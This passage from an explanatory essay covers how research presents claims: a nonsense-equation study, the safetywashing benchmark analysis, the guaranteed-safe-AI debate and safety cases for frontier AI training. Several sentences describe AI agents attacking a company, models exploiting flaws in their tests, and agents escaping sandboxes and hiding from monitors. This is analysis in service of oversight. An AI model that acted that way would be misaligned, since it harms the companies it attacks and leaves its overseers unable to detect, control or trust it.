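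Other statements are neither clearly theorems nor clearly rules of thumb. Yann Dauphin and colleagues argued that saddle points, not poor local minima, make neural networks hard to train. As evidence, they cited a physics result that in high dimensions the local minima of certain random functions are likely to be almost as low as the lowest point. "Almost as low" could mean that the gap vanishes as the number of dimensions grows, or only that it is small at typical settings. A proof could establish the first claim, and calculations at those settings could establish the second, but readers need to know which one the authors meant.

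### An equation that made no sense

Eriksson (2012), in *The nonsense math effect*, tested whether irrelevant mathematics impresses readers. He used Mechanical Turk to recruit 200 American adults who had a postgraduate degree, usually a master's, and experience of reading research reports. They read the abstracts of two published papers and rated the quality of the research from 0 to 100. One paper was about food sharing in a foraging community, and the other was about the job prospects of people with a criminal record.

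Each reader saw an extra sentence at the end of one of the two abstracts, chosen at random. The sentence introduced a mathematical model of "sequential effects" and gave an equation adapted from an unrelated paper on reaction times. Neither abstract mentions sequential effects or anything else the symbols could stand for.

The abstract with the equation scored 4.7 points higher on average. The table shows the difference by field, with 95% intervals calculated from the published standard deviations.

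| Field of degree | Readers | Advantage of added equation | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, science, technology | 69 | −1.3 | −5.9 to 3.3 |
| Medicine | 16 | 3.0 | −5.5 to 11.5 |
| Humanities, social science | 84 | 6.6 | 2.0 to 11.2 |
| Other, such as education | 31 | 13.9 | 5.4 to 22.4 |
| All | 200 | 4.7 | 1.8 to 7.6 |

The overall effect is unlikely to be due to chance, but it is modest given that the standard deviation of the difference was 21 points. The effect was at least as strong among people who had read more than 100 research reports as among those who had read 10 to 100.

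Eriksson's abstract slightly overstates the result by including medicine among the fields without the effect, because with only 16 readers, an advantage of 10 points is still possible.

Eriksson's experiment is weaker evidence about machine-learning reviewers, because most of them have the kind of degree whose holders showed no measurable effect. He did not test whether mathematical training was the reason. Reviewers might still be misled by a correct theorem about the wrong property, which is harder to recognise as irrelevant than his nonsense equation. The result applies more directly to the managers, journalists and officials who read abstracts without a technical background.

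### When a safety score measures general ability

A name can also lead readers to give a score more weight. Lipton and Steinhardt object to a 2017 paper that reported "dermatologist-level" classification of skin cancer. The program had a low error rate on images that resembled its training data, whereas dermatologists have to deal with unpredictable changes in their work. A benchmark name that contains "safety" or "alignment" can have the same effect.

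Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, examined what such benchmarks measure. "Safetywashing" is their word for presenting an improvement in general capability as an improvement in safety. Their method has three steps:

1. Collect the scores of 26 chat models on 12 tests of knowledge and reasoning, such as mathematics problems and medical questions.
2. Combine the 12 scores into one capabilities score, using the weighted sum along which the models differ most. This single number accounts for 71 percent of the variation.
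3. Rank the models by capabilities score and by safety score, and calculate the correlation between the two rankings.

The rank correlation, when no two models tie, is

1 − 6 × Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

where n is the number of models and d is the difference between a model's two ranks. For example, if the models that rank 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 in capability rank 2, 1, 3, 5 and 4 in safety, the correlation is 1 − 24/120 = 0.8.

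That is close to the result for MT-Bench, a set of 80 conversations that researchers use to measure alignment with human preferences. Its scores had a correlation of 79 percent with capability and 80 percent with the computing used in training. Chatbot Arena, where users vote for the better of two anonymous answers, had correlations of about 62 percent with both. Ordinary capability tests had an average correlation of 67.5 percent with one another, and Ren and colleagues call a correlation low if it is below 40 percent. A developer could therefore train a larger model, get a higher MT-Bench score and report it as progress in alignment.

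Ren and colleagues conclude that many safety benchmarks closely track capability, and that intuition is a poor guide to which ones do. They also note that safety can improve separately from capability, and cite methods that made models markedly more robust without necessarily making them more generally capable. They recommend that anyone who creates a new safety benchmark publish how closely its scores correlate with capability.

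With 26 models, the 95% interval for the Chatbot Arena correlation runs from about 30 to 82 percent, so the true correlation could be below the 40 percent cut-off. The interval for MT-Bench, about 57 to 90 percent, is clearly above it. Both intervals are probably too narrow, because several models come from the same family and aren't independent. The models, such as Llama-3 and Mixtral, are more than two years old, and the correlations may differ for newer ones.

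A more basic objection is that an improvement can matter for safety even if it comes from greater capability. Ren and colleagues note that more capable systems are less likely to cause random accidents, although they could do more harm if misused. A hospital that wants fewer dosage errors benefits from a reduction whatever its cause. A high correlation does undermine the claim that a particular safety technique caused the improvement. To support that claim, a developer can train the same model with and without the technique and check that the two versions have similar capabilities scores.

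A low correlation doesn't make a benchmark good either. If a coin toss decided every safety score, the correlation would be close to zero. Ren and colleagues likewise write that a low correlation doesn't necessarily indicate anything about a benchmark's quality.

### The dispute over "guaranteed safe" AI

Even a good safety benchmark covers only the cases that somebody tried, so some researchers want proofs for advanced AI systems. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* defends a family of proposals in which an AI system's outputs pass through a check before they affect the world. The check needs three components:

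- a world model, which predicts what would happen as a result of an output
- a safety specification, which defines the property that the outcome should have
- a verifier, which tries to prove that the outcome has this property in the world model, or to limit the probability that it doesn't

Critics such as Andrew Dickson and Zac Hatfield-Dodds doubt that this would live up to its name. They object that the difficulty moves from the proof into the world model and the specification. Dickson cites the spacecraft that landed the Perseverance rover on Mars. Engineers verified that its software would run correctly, but nobody proved that the spacecraft would land, or that a faulty transistor would not stop the computer. He also argues that a proof about the physical world would need far more detailed data about starting conditions than anyone can collect.

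Specifications raise a similar problem. A verifier might prove that a DNA synthesiser refuses every sequence on a list of known pathogens. To prove that it never produces anything harmful, the verifier would first need a definition of harm precise enough to cover sequences that nobody has studied.

The defenders reply that a world model doesn't have to be exact, as long as it is sound, meaning that it allows for everything the real system might do. For example, the state x of the one-state machine from the section on trained controllers changes at the rate −x + x³ plus any outside push. Suppose the engineers don't know the push but are sure that it never exceeds 0.3 in either direction. At x = 0.34, the controller's pull back towards zero, x − x³, is about as strong as the largest push. A machine that starts at its target of zero therefore never strays further than about 0.34, whatever the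 pattern of pushes.

If a push of 0.4 occurs, the model is no longer sound and the proof doesn't apply. The defenders propose adding a runtime monitor, a program that compares the real system with the model and switches to a backup controller when the two differ. In the example, the monitor could switch to a backup with twice the pull, u = −2x, as soon as x passes 0.34. Under a constant push of 0.4, the backup brings x back to about 0.2 if the switch happens before x reaches 1.3. But the backup also assumes a limit on the push, since a constant push above 1.09 would overcome it.

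One of the essay's examples shows how easily the two kinds of claim can be confused. Google DeepMind trained a table-tennis robot in a simulation that represented the soft rubber of the bat by three extra springs, and the robot beat some human opponents. This shows that a simplified model can be good enough to train a competent player, but not that anyone can build a sound model. The essay acknowledges that the simulation had no certified limit on its error.

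The two sides also disagree about what "guarantee" means. Dickson believes that the advocates want to prove failure rates of zero, and says that estimating the rates roughly would be a much more reasonable aim. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* calls this a false choice, because a verifier can also prove an upper bound, such as a probability of at most 1 percent that a component gets hotter than 15°C. A weaker kind of proof shows only that a calculation would approach a correct bound if it ran for long enough, so the figure it gives before then could be wrong. "At most 1 percent" means something different in each case, and an author should say which kind of proof she has.

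The essay claims only that the approach deserves serious investment, and the replies support that claim. They are less convincing for systems that deal with people. A proof within a model can't establish that the model includes everything that might happen, and it is much harder to set limits on what people might do than on how hard a machine might be pushed. The defenders hope that AI tools will soon make such models easier to build, but it isn't yet clear that they will. The name "guaranteed safe" also leaves out the most important assumption, that the world model is sound.

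### What developers offer when they have no proof

No developer has a proof of this kind for a frontier model (one of the most capable general-purpose AI systems). Some developers now turn to safety cases, which other safety-critical industries have long used. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) define safety cases as structured, defensible arguments that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) defines "safe enough" as posing no unacceptable risk, so somebody has to decide how much risk is acceptable.

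In September 2026, two months after its agents had attacked the AI company Hugging Face, OpenAI proposed in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally this documentation would amount to a safety case, but OpenAI calls that an "aspirational north star". It expects the rigour of aviation or nuclear power to be hard to match, because each new level of AI capability brings new complexity.

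*How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* (The Indian Express) groups the guidelines under alignment training, containment and monitoring. Developers would penalise models that exploit flaws in their tests, and use partly trained versions of a model to attack their own sandboxes (the closed environments where agents run). They would also keep tamper-proof records and run a live monitor that can pause training automatically. The guidelines apply to reinforcement learning but not to deployment.

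Most of this evidence would consist of measurements, and combining them requires further assumptions. Suppose a sandbox stops 99 percent of escape attempts, and a monitor catches 99 percent of escapes in tests. If the two fail independently, one attempt in 10,000 succeeds unnoticed. But an agent clever enough to escape may also be good at hiding. If the monitor misses half of the real escapes, one attempt in 200 succeeds unnoticed. A safety case should state which of these assumptions it uses and the evidence for it.

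In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, the blogger thezvi wrote that the proposal would greatly improve on current practice if OpenAI fully implemented it, but might still not be enough. By November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) listed safety cases among the processes the company had introduced. A developer that has made a safety case can write "we judge the risk acceptable for the following reasons", but not "we guarantee that the model is safe".

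### Rewording an abstract

An author can avoid most of these problems by following three rules:

1. Lead with the claim that the evidence supports best.
2. Put the main assumption in the same sentence as the guarantee. People repeat single sentences, and they rarely repeat a condition from the appendix.
3. Report the other kind of result as well, even if it is unfavourable.

For the first rule, it helps to ask, as Lipton and Steinhardt suggest, whether the author would rely on the explanation to make predictions or to get a system to work. If the author wouldn't rely on a theorem for either, it probably doesn't belong in the abstract.

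The planner for warehouse robots needs the simplest correction.

Before: "We present a safe planner for warehouse robots."

After rewording, the claim reads, "In 10,000 simulated trips, robots touched an obstacle 20 times with our planner and 50 times with the baseline. We have not proved that the planner avoids contact, and the simulation included no people."

The manager now has the information she needs to keep the barriers up.

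The next author has a provably stable algorithm that scores 2 percent lower than its rival.

Before: "Thanks to its stability guarantee, our algorithm learns more effectively than existing methods."

The reworded claim reads, "Our algorithm never diverges if its inputs lie between −1 and 1 and its step size is below 0.1. Over eight tasks with 40 seeds each, it scored 2 percent lower than the baseline (78.4 against 80.0; 95% interval for the difference, 0.3 to 2.9 points). The baseline diverged in 6 of its 320 runs, which we scored as zero."

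The guarantee comes first because it is the paper's best-supported claim. The two scores are needed because "2 percent lower" alone could mean a fall from 80 to 78. Many authors would write "competitive performance" instead, which hides that the algorithm did worse. The last sentence matters to anyone who can't risk a diverged run, and it keeps readers from subtracting the baseline's failures a second time.

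An author may worry that reviewers will reject the paper because of the lower score. Lipton and Steinhardt ask reviewers to consider whether they might have accepted the paper if the authors had done a worse job. A reviewer who would have accepted the paper without the comparison shouldn't reject it for including the comparison.

The last example is a controller for a robot arm, with a proof that covers stability but not safety.

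Before: "Our controller has formal stability guarantees and is therefore suitable for arms that work beside people."

The reworded claim reads, "In our model of the arm, the controller provably returns the arm to its target from any angle within 30 degrees, if the load is at most 2 kilograms. The proof does not limit how far the arm swings on the way. In 1,000 simulated returns, the arm left the marked work area 12 times."

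Those 12 exits don't contradict the stability theorem, but they disprove the claim that the arm always stays inside the marked area. To make that claim, the author would have to change the controller and prove that the arm stays inside from every allowed starting angle and with every allowed load.
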